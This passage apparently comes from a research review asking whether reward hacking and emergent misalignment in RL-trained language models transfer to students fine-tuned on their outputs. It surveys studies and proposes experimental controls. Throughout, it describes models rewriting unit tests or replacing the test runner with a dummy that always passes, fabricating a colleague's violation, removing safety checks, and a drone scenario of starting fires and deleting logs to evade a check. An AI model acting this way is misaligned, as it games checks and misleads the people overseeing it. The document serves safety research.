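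*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that distilled reasoners gave stereotyped responses to benign prompts 10.5% of the time, compared with 4.9% for instruction-tuned models. But the distilled models also leaked less private data (49.7% against 96.5% in one attack setting) and refused more often. The stereotypes may come from the teacher, as the paper suggests, or from the fine-tuning, and comparing these two groups of models can't show which.

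According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, DeepSeek-R1 went through a second RL stage that used a safety reward model trained on 106,000 prompts, but no similar safety training is documented for DeepSeek's distilled models. If a distilled model complies with harmful requests more often than R1 does, the reason may only be that it lacks the safety training R1 received.

It is hard to predict how much a student will forget, so researchers need to measure forgetting in each experiment. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) studies forgetting using simple bell-shaped distributions. SFT could cause less forgetting than RL when the starting distribution had one peak, but RL was more robust when it had several, which is arguably closer to how a language model behaves.

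### The controls

The first control is same-base distillation, in which the student starts from the same base model as the RL-trained model. Without it, researchers may mistake a difference between base models for an effect of RL, as they could with DeepSeek's released students, which start from other base models.

A second student should train on outputs from the teacher's pre-RL version, using the same prompts, number of samples and settings. This prevents researchers from attributing the effects of fine-tuning itself to the RL-trained teacher. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) includes such a control, a student trained identically on text from an unmodified copy of the reference model.

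Tang and Yen show why such a baseline is useful. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept risks of harm to people and another to avoid them. In an on-policy distillation experiment, these teachers and the original model each scored the answers of a smaller Qwen2.5-7B student. The students avoided harm in 28.4% of test scenarios with the harm-accepting teacher, 35.8% with the harm-avoiding teacher and 35.5% with the original model. The results from the two trained teachers alone would not have shown that the harm-accepting teacher accounted for almost all of the gap between them.

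The pre-RL student is a weak control for damage from fine-tuning. It starts as a copy of the model that wrote its data, so its expected SFT loss is already at its minimum before training begins. Only sampling noise, repeated passes and any filtering will change its weights, and it will probably change much less than the student of the RL-trained model.

To deal with this problem, researchers can repeat the RL run with the scoring flaw fixed, so that the new teacher learns the skills without the hack, and then fine-tune another copy of the starting model on its trajectories. If this student misbehaves as much as the hacking teacher's student, the hacking content is not the reason. If only the hacking teacher's student misbehaves, learning to reason like an RL-trained model cannot be the whole explanation.

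Tang and Yen's SFT experiments come close to this comparison, but their teachers' different attitudes to risk did not come from RL. The researchers trained a harm-accepting and a harm-avoiding teacher on the same 22 scenarios. They also trained a neutral teacher in the same format, and its harm avoidance did not differ significantly from the original model's. The original model and the three teachers then answered questions drawn from a pool of 16,364 in science and mathematics. The researchers kept only questions that all four had answered correctly at least once, so that the students trained on identical questions with correct answers. The Qwen2.5-7B student of the harm-avoiding teacher avoided harm in 58.7% of scenarios, compared with 31.0% for the harm-accepting teacher's student.

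The effect varied with the pair of models. Students based on IBM's Granite-4.1-8B differed by 23.5 points with the Qwen teachers, but showed little difference with teachers built from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. Researchers who tested only the Mistral and Granite pair could have concluded that the attitude does not transfer.

Researchers should also compare models of equal skill, so that they don't mistake incompetence for honesty. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings so that they could match performance. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) uses a stricter match for models with implanted quirks, selecting the version of each student that shows the quirk at a rate within one standard error of its teacher's, and on fewer than 1.5% of control prompts. In the three-model test, the match has to be on skill, because matching on misbehaviour would fix the result in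 advance. The skill tests also need tasks without an exploit, or hacks will count as successes. Researchers can also tell the student to cheat, to check whether it is able to.

Researchers can save versions of each model throughout training and compare those that have moved equally far from the starting model, which helps avoid mistaking general damage for an inherited tendency. In the image-classifier experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, the KL divergence from the starting model's outputs accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while three measures of change in the weights accounted for between 34% and 58%. Distance in outputs is therefore the better measure, though given Luo and colleagues' criticism, it should be measured partly on prompts similar to the honesty tests. A student may have to move further from the starting model than its teacher did to reach the same skill,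 so matching skill and matching distance may require separate comparisons.

Researchers need to repeat the experiment with several random seeds to avoid generalizing from one unusual run. They have to repeat the RL too, because one RL run may find an exploit that another misses. Training five students on a single teacher's outputs shows how reliably that teacher's behaviour transfers, but not whether other RL runs would produce the same behaviour.

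Some tests should differ greatly from the training prompts, to distinguish copying one exploit from acquiring a broader tendency to misbehave. For example, a student trained on outputs that overwrite test functions could be given a task where it can fake a laboratory measurement. Tests close to the training prompts are also needed, because a student may misbehave only when it encounters cues from its training data.

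The tests should also cover different kinds of behaviour. The teachers in *Imprinting* shifted their students' willingness to risk harm, but two tests of compliance with harmful requests showed no consistent pattern. Tang and Yen also included scenarios that put only property at risk. In these scenarios, the students of the harm-avoiding Qwen teacher pursued their goal less often than the untrained students did, so part of their apparent concern for people may have been general caution.

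The table lists the main explanations for each outcome and the comparison that would help to separate them.

| Outcome | Possible explanation | Control that helps to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Student is misaligned | Visible bad trajectories taught the tendency | Replace them with honest answers to the same prompts |
| | Bad trajectories were too subtle to find | Question the student during training, then check the trajectories it identifies |
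| | Outputs revealed the teacher's internal structure | Remove visible hacks and compare students from the same and different bases; gives only a clue |
| | Training favours schemers in any capable model | Student of a well-behaved RL teacher with equal skill |
| | Fine-tuning damaged the student | Student of the pre-RL teacher; equal distance from the base |
| Student copies the exploit but nothing broader | It learned a narrow habit | Tests far from the training prompts, with more data |
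| Student is honest | The tendency needs optimization for reward | No single control; gains support as the explanations below fail |
| | Too little data | As many samples as the RL run used |
| | Prompts never evoked the behaviour | Training prompts on which the teacher misbehaves; tests near and far |
| | Filtering removed the relevant content | Student trained on unfiltered trajectories |
| | Student's base model resists the tendency | Same base as the teacher |
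| | Student is too weak, or damage hides the tendency | Equal skill; instruct the student to cheat |
| | Student predicts a range of agents | Many samples on each unfamiliar prompt |
| Results differ between runs | Chance in RL or in fine-tuning | Several seeds for both |

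## Experiments that compare reward training with fine-tuning on matched samples

To compare RL with SFT fairly, researchers can make the runs sample-matched by giving both the same number of training samples and ideally the same prompts. Matching the source of the samples is harder. In the three-model design, the student imitates text written by the RL-trained model. In the closest published comparisons, the text usually comes from a model that researchers told to misbehave, so in those cases RL and SFT don't train on the same trajectories.

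### Rewarding wrong answers

Wang and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with both SFT and RL. For SFT, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 user requests in each of several areas, such as health and car maintenance, and then write three answers to each request: one correct, one obviously wrong and one subtly wrong. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers. For RL, they trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 6,000 prompts generated in the same way. The model wrote its own answers, and a grader built on OpenAI's o1 rewarded the inaccurate ones. In control runs, a grader rewarded accurate answers instead.

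The RL runs covered insecure code and advice on health, law and car maintenance. Wang and colleagues asked each model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and measured the percentage of answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Before training, o3-mini scored 0%. Misalignment generally rose during training when the grader rewarded wrong answers. Models rewarded for right answers soon earned nearly full reward and never showed any misalignment. One run, which rewarded o3-mini for wrong health advice, collapsed without ever earning much reward and produced no misalignment.

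So RL can produce broad misalignment without any bad text to copy. Wang and colleagues argue that SFT on answers from a model prompted to be wrong could transfer much of that prompt's effect to the student, because text contains a lot of information, whereas a grader returns only one number per answer. If that is enough, they suggest, broad misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

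This doesn't establish the pressure explanation, because o3-mini was training on its own wrong answers throughout. The GPT-4o runs can't separate the effect of those answers from the effect of the reward. They used a different starting model, slightly different prompts and text from a prompted GPT-4o, so they resemble the three-model design but aren't an instance of it. Misalignment appeared in substantially fewer steps under SFT than under RL, but the two speeds are hard to compare because the models were different.

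The same paper also uses both methods to study reward hacking. Wang and colleagues used RL to train a model in the o3-mini family on programming tasks with a weak grader, which failed to notice when the model modified the unit tests (small programs that check the code). By the end of training, the model was hacking about 80% of the time, while a copy trained with a stricter grader hardly ever tried. For SFT, they fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic solutions that cheated on their tests, and another copy on solutions that did not.

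None of these four models gave a misaligned answer to the 44 questions. In more specific tests, both hacking models were more likely than their honest counterparts to state answers they could only have obtained with tools they did not have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of their assigned objective. The GPT-4o hacking model also invented more facts about events after its training data ended, but the o3-mini one did not. Misbehaviour therefore spread in a broadly similar way under both methods here, as the content explanation would predict, although again the SFT text did not come from the RL-trained model.

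### The influence of the starting model

The two methods differed more when Wang and colleagues repeated the experiments with "helpful-only" versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini, which had not received the usual safety training. The change made little difference under SFT, but under RL the helpful-only models became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained ones, even though both versions of o3-mini had started at 0% misalignment. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more for on-policy training, in which the model learns from text it has just written, than for off-policy training, in which the text comes from elsewhere.

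The formula for the RL optimum shows why this is plausible. If two answers $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt earn the same reward, the reward terms cancel and

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}$$

When a grader rewards two kinds of answer equally, RL makes both more likely but leaves their ratio unchanged. Suppose a grader gives the same reward to wrong answers about brakes whether they are muddled or malicious. If 1 in 1,000 of a safety-trained model's wrong answers is malicious, that share stays the same even if RL makes nearly all of the model's answers wrong. If a helpful-only model starts at 1 in 20, it stays at 1 in 20. SFT on a fixed dataset instead pushes both models towards the dataset's share of malicious answers.

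These numbers are invented, and in real training the model doesn't reach the optimum and its answers aren't independent of each other. The evidence is also weaker than the argument. The SFT result comes from GPT-4o and the RL result from o3-mini, so the different pattern could reflect the models rather than the methods. A direct test would train both versions of one model by both methods.

If the hypothesis is right, the teacher and student should not only come from the same model family but also have had the same safety training beforehand. A teacher that began as a helpful-only model may write malicious text that a safety-trained model would almost never have produced under the same reward. SFT on that text could then give a safety-trained student a habit that it would not have learned through its own RL.

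### Text from the model itself

A comparison without reward shows how much it matters which model wrote the training text. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers used a system prompt to tell GPT-4.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to answer trivia questions with obvious falsehoods. They selected 6,000 questions that both models had answered confidently and wrongly. They kept the system prompt and fine-tuned each model separately on its own answers and on the other model's. The questions, number of samples and prompt were the same, so the only difference was which model had written the answers.

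A model hardly changes when it trains on an unfiltered sample of its own outputs. The researchers therefore discarded every answer containing a word that began with "a", which made even a model's own text slightly unusual for it.

When the training prompt was present, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% of the time after training on Qwen's. The version trained on its own answers showed no misalignment with two similarly worded prompts, one of which asked for right answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 was also much less misaligned after training on its own text, but Qwen3-32B was not. In a further experiment with five datasets for DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B, misalignment was higher when the training text was less probable under the model.

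Unfamiliar text can therefore make SFT look worse than RL for reasons unrelated to reward. If a study compares an RL-trained model with a model fine-tuned on the outputs of a different, prompted model, the two differ in how familiar their training text was as well as in reward. Same-base distillation reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Including reasoning in the training text also affects how misaligned the model becomes. *Conditional misalignment* describes fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3.1 on wrong answers that Qwen3-32B had written after reasoning. Under the training prompt, 3.1% of the model's answers were misaligned when the reasoning was kept, compared with 6.3% when it was removed. The researchers suggest that the reasoning gives a harmless explanation for the falsehood, which is that the user asked for it. Training a student only on final answers may therefore remove an explanation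 that was present throughout the teacher's RL, which could make the student more misaligned than the teacher.

In distillation, a teacher can write the training text, score the student's text, or both. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (Askin et al., 2026) separates these roles by comparing SFT with off-policy and on-policy distillation. With the teacher fixed, changing the data changed how much misalignment a student inherited, while the teacher determined which domains and tasks the misalignment transferred to most strongly. The teachers passed on misalignment through seemingly benign data, so the finding may not apply to trajectories full of visible hacks. Still, it suggests that researchers who replace RL trajectories with similar-looking text from another source could change where a student misbehaves as well as how often.

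### What equal sample counts leave unequal

Two runs that use the same number of samples can differ greatly in how far they train after the model has learned the behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested models at intervals during fine-tuning and found that emergent misalignment appeared late, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task. Stopping early eliminated the misalignment and preserved an average of 93% of task performance.

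In RL with GRPO, the model almost stops changing when every attempt in a group hacks and earns full reward, because there is no difference in reward to learn from. *Shallow Beliefs* describes this happening in its RL runs. Each run received roughly the updates needed to switch from honest attempts to hacking, and few after that. SFT, by contrast, continues to raise the probability of the training text even when the model already hacks every time.

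In a sample-matched comparison, the SFT model may train well past convergence while the RL-trained model does not. If the SFT model is more misaligned, that alone could explain the difference. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) raises the related concern that many claims about which narrow data cause the most misalignment overlook simple settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update.

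*Retaining by Doing* reports that SFT typically needed a high learning rate to do well on the new task, and that this often came with severe forgetting. Lowering the rate reduced forgetting, but the model then performed worse on the new task, even with more passes through the data. This is another reason to compare versions saved throughout both runs, and not only at a single matched sample count.

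### RL runs with little broad misalignment

The three-model test requires a teacher that has the tendency in question, and RL doesn't reliably produce one. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. Golechha and colleagues report that the models in that study learned to reward hack in Anthropic's own RL environments and then became misaligned on unrelated tests. Outsiders don't have those environments or the weights of Anthropic's model, Claude, so the replication used open models and tools.

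The researchers used RL to train two sizes each of Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS on competitive programming problems. The models could use three hacks to pass the tests without solving the problem, such as ending the program early with a code that signals success. In one setting, the prompt described the hacks and asked the model not to use them. In another, the prompt did not mention the hacks, but the researchers had already fine-tuned the model on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts that described them. To see what RL did without hacking, they repeated the training with the hacks disabled.

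The misalignment score in the table is an average over six tests. The last column gives the result of one of them, in which the model works as a trading assistant and can gain influence by fabricating a violation by a human colleague. The rows for hints in the prompt show some of the most misaligned runs in that setting.

| How the model knew of the hacks | Model | Misalignment score | Framed a colleague |
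|---|---|---|---|
| Hints in the prompt | Olmo 7B | 4.0% | 18% |
| Hints in the prompt | GPT-OSS 20B | 4.1% | 4% |
| Hints in the prompt | Olmo 32B | 6.4% | 27% |
| Invented documents | Olmo 7B, two runs | 12.8%, 10.0% | 65%, 39% |
| Invented documents | Olmo 32B, two runs | 6.3%, 5.7% | 25%, 15% |
| Invented documents | GPT-OSS, both sizes | Never learned to hack | – |

Golechha and colleagues conclude that reward hacking appeared consistently but emergent misalignment did not. Even their most misaligned result, from an Olmo 7B run, is hard to interpret because the model also drifted slightly towards misalignment when the researchers ran RL with the hacks disabled. When they accidentally combined the documents with the hints, GPT-OSS 120B learned to hack, but its misalignment score fell.

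Some of the misalignment also arose before RL. Fine-tuning on the documents about hacking was enough to raise the scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, though not those of the two smaller models. For the two larger models, comparing the original model with the final one would therefore overstate RL's effect. As a benchmark for SFT, Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 32B on insecure code, a standard way to cause emergent misalignment, and its score rose by only about 4 percentage points. Open models of this size may be hard to misalign broadly by any method, in which case the weak results are little evidence about RL in particular.

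With a stronger KL penalty, models in these runs more often tried to solve the problem honestly in their reasoning and then hacked anyway, so their trajectories left out the reasoning behind the hack. Golechha and colleagues suspect, from very few runs, that this may lead to less emergent misalignment, because a hack that the model never discusses may be closer to a memorized trick. If they are right, two teachers with the same hacking rate could have quite different effects on their students, depending on how openly each one reasons about hacking.

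### Hacking without any misaligned character

Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found even less broad misalignment. They trained GPT-OSS 120B and Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of programming environments with flawed scoring. The models read no documents about the hacks beforehand, so they had to discover them. In one environment, the researchers thought they had ruled out any single hack that would work everywhere, but GPT-OSS found one. It replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success, often after writing "let's cheat".

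Both models also hacked more often outside their training environments, for example by cheating in a chess match against a strong program. But their scores on the six tests from Anthropic's study stayed around zero, except on one test that Kimi sometimes failed both before and after RL. Around 1% of their answers to general questions about their views and wishes were misaligned. Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to provoke misalignment by telling the model during training that reward hacking was evil and that it must never hack. Hacking fell briefly and then returned, while scores on the other tests barely changed.

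The same two models did become emergently misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov repeated the original experiment, using SFT on insecure code. This seems to contradict the pressure explanation, since the models behaved well outside hacking after RL but not after SFT, but the training content also differed. Secretly giving a user dangerous code may suggest a malicious character more strongly than cheating on a test does. Fine-tuning a student on the hacks that the RL-trained models wrote would remove that difference, but the post doesn't include that experiment.

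Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a set of hacks rather than a general disposition, and they consider several reasons. Training on varied hacks may teach a model separate tricks, while repeating a single hack may teach it to see itself as a cheat. Documents or prompts about hacking may activate an association between hacking and bad character that was missing in their runs. Their RL may also have been too weak. Near the end of one run, GPT-OSS began to write random tokens in a small share of its attempts, which suggests a problem with the settings. A reply below the post suggests that the effect of RL depends on how consistent a model's character is at the start, while the effect of SFT on other models' text does not. This explanation is close to the hypothesis about starting models.

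One commenter adds that several unpublished attempts to cause emergent misalignment by rewarding hacks also failed. Nobody can check this, but researchers have more reason to publish attempts that work, so the published record may make the effect look more common than it is.

### When hacking does spread

*Shallow Beliefs* provides the clearest open case of the opposite result. The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests that an honest solution would fail. The prompt described the available hacks. In five runs where the model learned to hack, misalignment rose as the hacking began. Misalignment did not rise this way in runs where the model never learned to hack, or in models trained in a version of the environment without the flaws.

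Other runs in the same RL environment test more directly whether reward pressure is enough to cause misalignment. They added a line to the prompt saying that reward hacking was acceptable in this case, a technique called inoculation prompting. These models also learned to hack, but their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never hacked. Since the models trained with and without the added line earned reward for the same behaviour, optimization for reward cannot be sufficient to cause broad misalignment in this setting. The misalignment depended on the context in which the model hacked, which supports the content explanation if "content" includes the prompt.

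Caution is warranted because Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit from inoculation prompts in their own runs, and because the tests normally leave out the training prompt. The trivia experiments showed that a model can look well behaved until that prompt is added back.

### A teacher with nothing to pass on

Distilling Yudelson and Ivanov's RL-trained models could show whether the tendency to hack transfers to a student, but not whether broad misalignment does, because the teachers have almost none. A student without broad misalignment would seem to support the pressure explanation, even though it had only copied its teacher.

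A weak tendency to misbehave causes a similar problem. Suppose a teacher misbehaves in 4% of test episodes and its student in 2%. Researchers would need about 1,100 episodes per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. If the teacher misbehaves in 65% of episodes and the student in half as many, about 33 episodes per model are enough. The test in which Olmo 7B framed a colleague would therefore be far more useful than an average over six tests, most of which showed little change.

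Running more episodes does not reduce the variation between RL runs, though. The two Olmo 7B runs that learned about the hacks from documents differed only in their random seed, but one framed a colleague in 65% of episodes and the other in 39%. If a student trained on outputs from the 65% run scored 39%, it might have lost part of the tendency, or the difference might be due to chance.

### The missing experiment

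As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment in which researchers fine-tune an RL run's starting model on the trajectories from that run and test the resulting model for misalignment. Someone may have described one in an obscure post or run one inside a company.

The closest experiment to a matched comparison is in Anthropic's study. According to *Conditional misalignment*, MacDiarmid and colleagues rewrote the prompts of existing episodes to say that hacking was acceptable, then fine-tuned a model on the result by SFT. The model became misaligned, especially on tests in which it acted as an agent. This would be strong evidence for the content explanation if an RL-trained model had written the episodes and fine-tuning had started from the same weights as that model's RL training, but the description doesn't specify either. The rewritten prompts also mean that the fine-tuned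 model did not train on the same text as any RL-trained model.

The distillation experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues and by Hou and colleagues come close to this design, but they measured forgetting and reasoning skills, and neither included a teacher model that cheated.

The materials for the missing experiment are now available. Golechha and colleagues have released their checkpoints, including those from the Olmo 7B run in which the model framed a colleague in 65% of episodes. The Llama environment in *Shallow Beliefs* is also open. It may be the better choice, because misalignment followed hacking across five runs and each run took only 24 training steps. Researchers could save every attempt a model makes during RL, then train one student on the attempts that passed and a second on new trajectories from the finished model. Almost all the passing attempts would be hacks, because the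 tests in this environment are wrong. The first student would train on text that RL had reinforced, while the second would train on the more uniform behaviour of a model that hacks nearly every time.

The Llama models hacked under a prompt that described the hacks, and adding one sentence to that prompt prevented broad misalignment. Researchers should therefore keep the prompt exactly as it was when they train the student, because removing or rewording it would change the content along with the reward. They should then test the student both with and without the prompt. If the student hacks as often as its teacher under the original prompt but shows none of the teacher's broader misalignment with or without it, that would be better evidence for the pressure explanation than any of these experiments has produced.

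## Experiments that fine-tune on demonstrations of cheating

Several groups have fine-tuned models on examples of cheating and tested what the models learned. None used the full three-model design, but one took its examples from a reasoning model that cheated without being told to, then trained the fine-tuned models further with RL.

### Countdown-Code

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) based a programming task on the Countdown numbers game. The player must combine a few numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target, using each number exactly once. One problem gave the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target 57.

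The model gets two short Python files. The solution file contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the test file contains a function that checks the answer. The model returns edited versions of both, so it can solve the problem, change the numbers or target to make the problem easier, or rewrite the check so that it always passes.

The proxy reward depends on whether the returned test passes, and the true reward depends on whether the answer solves the original problem. A program can check the arithmetic exactly, so the researchers could measure hacking on this task without a judge.

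For the SFT data, the researchers collected about 16,000 trajectories from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with summaries in place of its full reasoning. They didn't ask o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes rewrote the check when it couldn't find a solution. They then filtered the trajectories by outcome, using the proxy reward, which left 15,599. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, were hacks.

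Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight Qwen and Llama models by RL alone, with the proxy reward and a small reward for correct formatting. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack, while the other six got better at the game. The researchers then took models from this group of six, fine-tuned them on the o4-mini trajectories, and ran RL on them again. The table shows hacking rates for five of them.

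| Model | RL alone | After SFT | RL after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Did not learn to hack | Near zero | 96.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Did not learn to hack | Near zero | Peaked at 80–90% during training |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Did not learn to hack | Near zero | Under 20% |
| Qwen3-4B | Did not learn to hack | Near zero | Under 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Did not learn to hack | Near zero | Near zero |

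The 96.3% figure comes from a final evaluation in which the model always chose its most likely next token. When the researchers sampled its answers at random, the rate was 85.0%. As Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B learned to hack, their true reward fell, so hacks were replacing honest solutions the models had been able to find.

The models that resisted might have seen too few hacks. To test this, Khalifa and colleagues made datasets of 2,000 trajectories in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks, and repeated SFT and RL with three small models. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80% with all three mixtures, though it got there sooner when the share was higher. With 5% hacks, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%. With 10% or 20% hacks, both reached between 45% and 52%.

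The share of hacks seems to matter more than their number. The 5% mixture contained 100 hacks, about half as many as the full dataset, yet it led to far more hacking in Llama-3.2-3B. This may be because the full dataset also had about 15,400 honest solutions, which made the model better at the game and less dependent on hacks.

Honest solutions may also explain an odd result for Qwen2.5-3B. SFT on data with 5% hacks was followed by less hacking than RL alone, under which the model had reached a hacking rate of about 60%. Cheating demonstrations in a dataset do not always make a model cheat more, because the rest of the data also affects its behavior.

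### A clean student that later cheats

After SFT, the Qwen2.5-7B student hardly ever cheated, although its RL-trained teacher sometimes did. RL then made the student hack almost every time, while the same RL did not make the original Qwen2.5-7B hack at all. SFT had therefore changed the student in a way that the test straight afterwards did not detect. If the researchers had stopped after SFT, their result would have counted towards the pressure explanation in the three-model test.

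Part of the reason is that the teacher cheated so rarely. A student that copied a 1.2% hacking rate perfectly would have about a 30% chance of showing no hacks in 100 attempts.

EleutherAI's *Reward hacking indicators* illustrates how rarely a model may hack early in training that later makes it hack often. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on programming exploits and measured its hacking at intervals. The model hacked twice in about 10,000 attempts at the first checkpoint and 61% of the time by the last. For four types of exploit, it produced no hacks at the first three checkpoints, but its rate on them eventually reached 44%. The later training was further SFT rather than RL, but a test at an early checkpoint would have been just as misleading.

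A student may also be able to cheat but do so only when asked. In its earlier fine-tuning experiment, EleutherAI trained models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 other types. When the prompt asked for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in under 5%. Testing the Qwen student only on ordinary prompts would have missed most of what it had learned.

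Researchers running the three-model test could therefore add a short RL run at the end. They would use the same flawed environment to train the hacking teacher's student, a student fine-tuned on honest trajectories, and the starting model, then compare how quickly each learns to hack.

Khalifa and colleagues ran nearly this experiment with Qwen2.5-7B. Besides the two runs already described, they removed every hack from the o4-mini data before SFT and then ran the same RL. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest in any of their conditions for this model. Neither RL alone nor RL after SFT on honest trajectories made this model hack; it needed both the cheating content and the reward.

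The researchers also tried leaving the hacks in the SFT data and subtracting 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward for a hack. Every penalty kept the hacking rate below 20%, even the smallest, with which a hack still earned 0.75 and a failed honest attempt earned nothing. For this model, either removing the demonstrations or rewarding hacks less than honest solutions prevented most of the hacking.

This interaction doesn't fit well with the original hypothesis, which treats content and pressure as alternative causes. When a tendency needs both, a student trained only on the content can look honest, and so can a model trained only with the reward. Researchers who ran just one of these comparisons would attribute the tendency to whichever factor they had left out.

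### Did SFT only make the hack easier to find?

SFT may only have made the student likely enough to rewrite the test that it did so by chance during RL, where the reward reinforced that particular edit. SFT may not have given the student any inclination to cheat.

Small differences in the probability of cheating could easily matter this much. RL used batches of 32 with eight attempts per problem, so if each batch held 32 problems, the first 100 steps covered 25,600 attempts. A model that rewrites the test once in 1,000 attempts would do so about 26 times in those steps, while one that does it once in a million would have about a 2.5% chance of doing it at all. An ordinary evaluation would show no cheating by either model, but RL would have cheating to reinforce only in the first.

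Once RL has found the hack of rewriting the test, that hack has an advantage unrelated to the model's character. At the theoretical RL optimum, hacks and honest successes would keep their original ratio because both earn the same reward, but Qwen2.5-7B moved far from that ratio. This is probably because a model has to start searching for a solution before it is clear whether the search will succeed, so RL cannot easily reinforce only the successful searches. Rewriting the test works every time, so RL reinforces it more consistently.

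The results for Llama-3.2-3B also fit the view that hacks in the SFT data only help RL find the exploit, because with more hacks in the data, hacking started sooner but reached the same final level. In the two small Qwen models, however, the gap between the 5% mixture and the others persisted.

The type of hack supports the same conclusion. After SFT and RL, Qwen2.5-7B almost always cheated by rewriting the test, as o4-mini had. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to hack through RL alone, always changed the target instead. On the problem with the target 57, it tried several sums, got 175, and made 175 the new target. Khalifa and colleagues infer that the demonstrations taught a specific exploit as well as a tendency to cheat. The two models differ in size, so some of the difference in their hacks may come from the models rather than the training.

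The evidence for a broader tendency to hack comes from ordinary programming problems. The trained models attempted problems from HumanEval, a common programming benchmark, with up to three tests visible and the rest hidden. GPT-5-nano then judged whether solutions that passed the visible tests were hacks, and its judgments showed moderate to substantial agreement with human labels. The hacking rate among these solutions was 3% for the original Qwen2.5-7B and 38% after SFT and RL. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it rose from 4% to 41%. On a harder set of LeetCode problems, the rates after RL were between 10% and 14%.

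In these hacks, the models wrote solutions that just returned the answers the visible tests expected, rather than rewriting the check. When asked for a function that finds a number's largest divisor smaller than itself, Qwen2.5-7B wrote one that always returned 1, because both visible tests expected 1. A model that had learned only to rewrite a test file would not do this.

But these models reached those rates only after RL had rewarded them for a great deal of hacking, so the broader tendency may have come from RL rather than from the demonstrations. Qwen3-8B's rate on HumanEval was only 3% after SFT and rose to 17% after RL, so there is little sign that SFT alone taught this model a general habit of cheating.

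Describing a hack to a model can affect later RL less than demonstrating it. In *Research note on negated reward hacking*, models learned about certain hacks from documents but did not use them during RL, instead hard-coding the expected answers, which was easier. *Shallow Beliefs* fine-tuned a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with being aligned, but the model still became more misaligned when it learned to hack during RL. The documents in these experiments did not have the lasting influence that the o4-mini hacks had, though the models and tasks were different.

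A better test would distinguish learning one exploit from learning an inclination to cheat. Researchers could fine-tune one student on trajectories that rewrite the test and another on honest trajectories, then run RL on both in an environment where the test file is locked but some other exploit works. If the first student finds the new exploit sooner, SFT taught it more than how to rewrite the test. If both take equally long, the Countdown-Code result would be explained by SFT making that one exploit easier to find.

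The warning for the three-model test holds whether a model just happens to know an exploit or looks for ways to cheat. The distinction matters a great deal for scheming, though, because a model that looks for ways to cheat is more worrying. Khalifa and colleagues did not test for scheming or other deliberate deception.

### Demonstrations written for the purpose

Other researchers have written the demonstrations themselves, which lets them choose what kind of cheating the student model is trained on. Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) did this in *School of Reward Hacks*, using harmless tasks with flawed grading. In one, the user asks for a haiku and explains that the grade depends on its syllables and the number of nature-related words. The demonstration is a string of words such as "tree" and "river" that barely reads as a poem.

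After fine-tuning on these examples, GPT-4.1 gave some misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The full dataset produced the most misalignment, the literary examples alone produced some, and the programming examples alone produced none.

The null result for programming examples fits what Wang and colleagues found after SFT and what Yudelson and Ivanov found after RL. Learning to cheat on programming tests seems to cause little broad misalignment under either method.

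*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes an experiment on whether minor cheating leads to serious cheating. The researchers had a language model write thousands of scenarios. In each one, an AI agent chooses from a list of commands, and the prompt explains how it will earn its reward. In one scenario, a drone inspects a burnt warehouse and earns a point for every hot spot it detects. It can earn more by setting fire to pallets with its welding torch, then deleting the torch from its log before an automatic check. The prompt makes clear that this is forbidden.

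The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about 750 scenarios in which hacking would do only minor harm. Each scenario came with a response that earned the maximum reward, by hacking where that was possible. They then tested the model on scenarios in which a successful hack required causing serious harm and avoiding detection.

| Training scenarios | Successful hacks before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
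| Minor harm, half with oversight | 28% | 78% |
| Minor harm, none with oversight | 23% | 50% |

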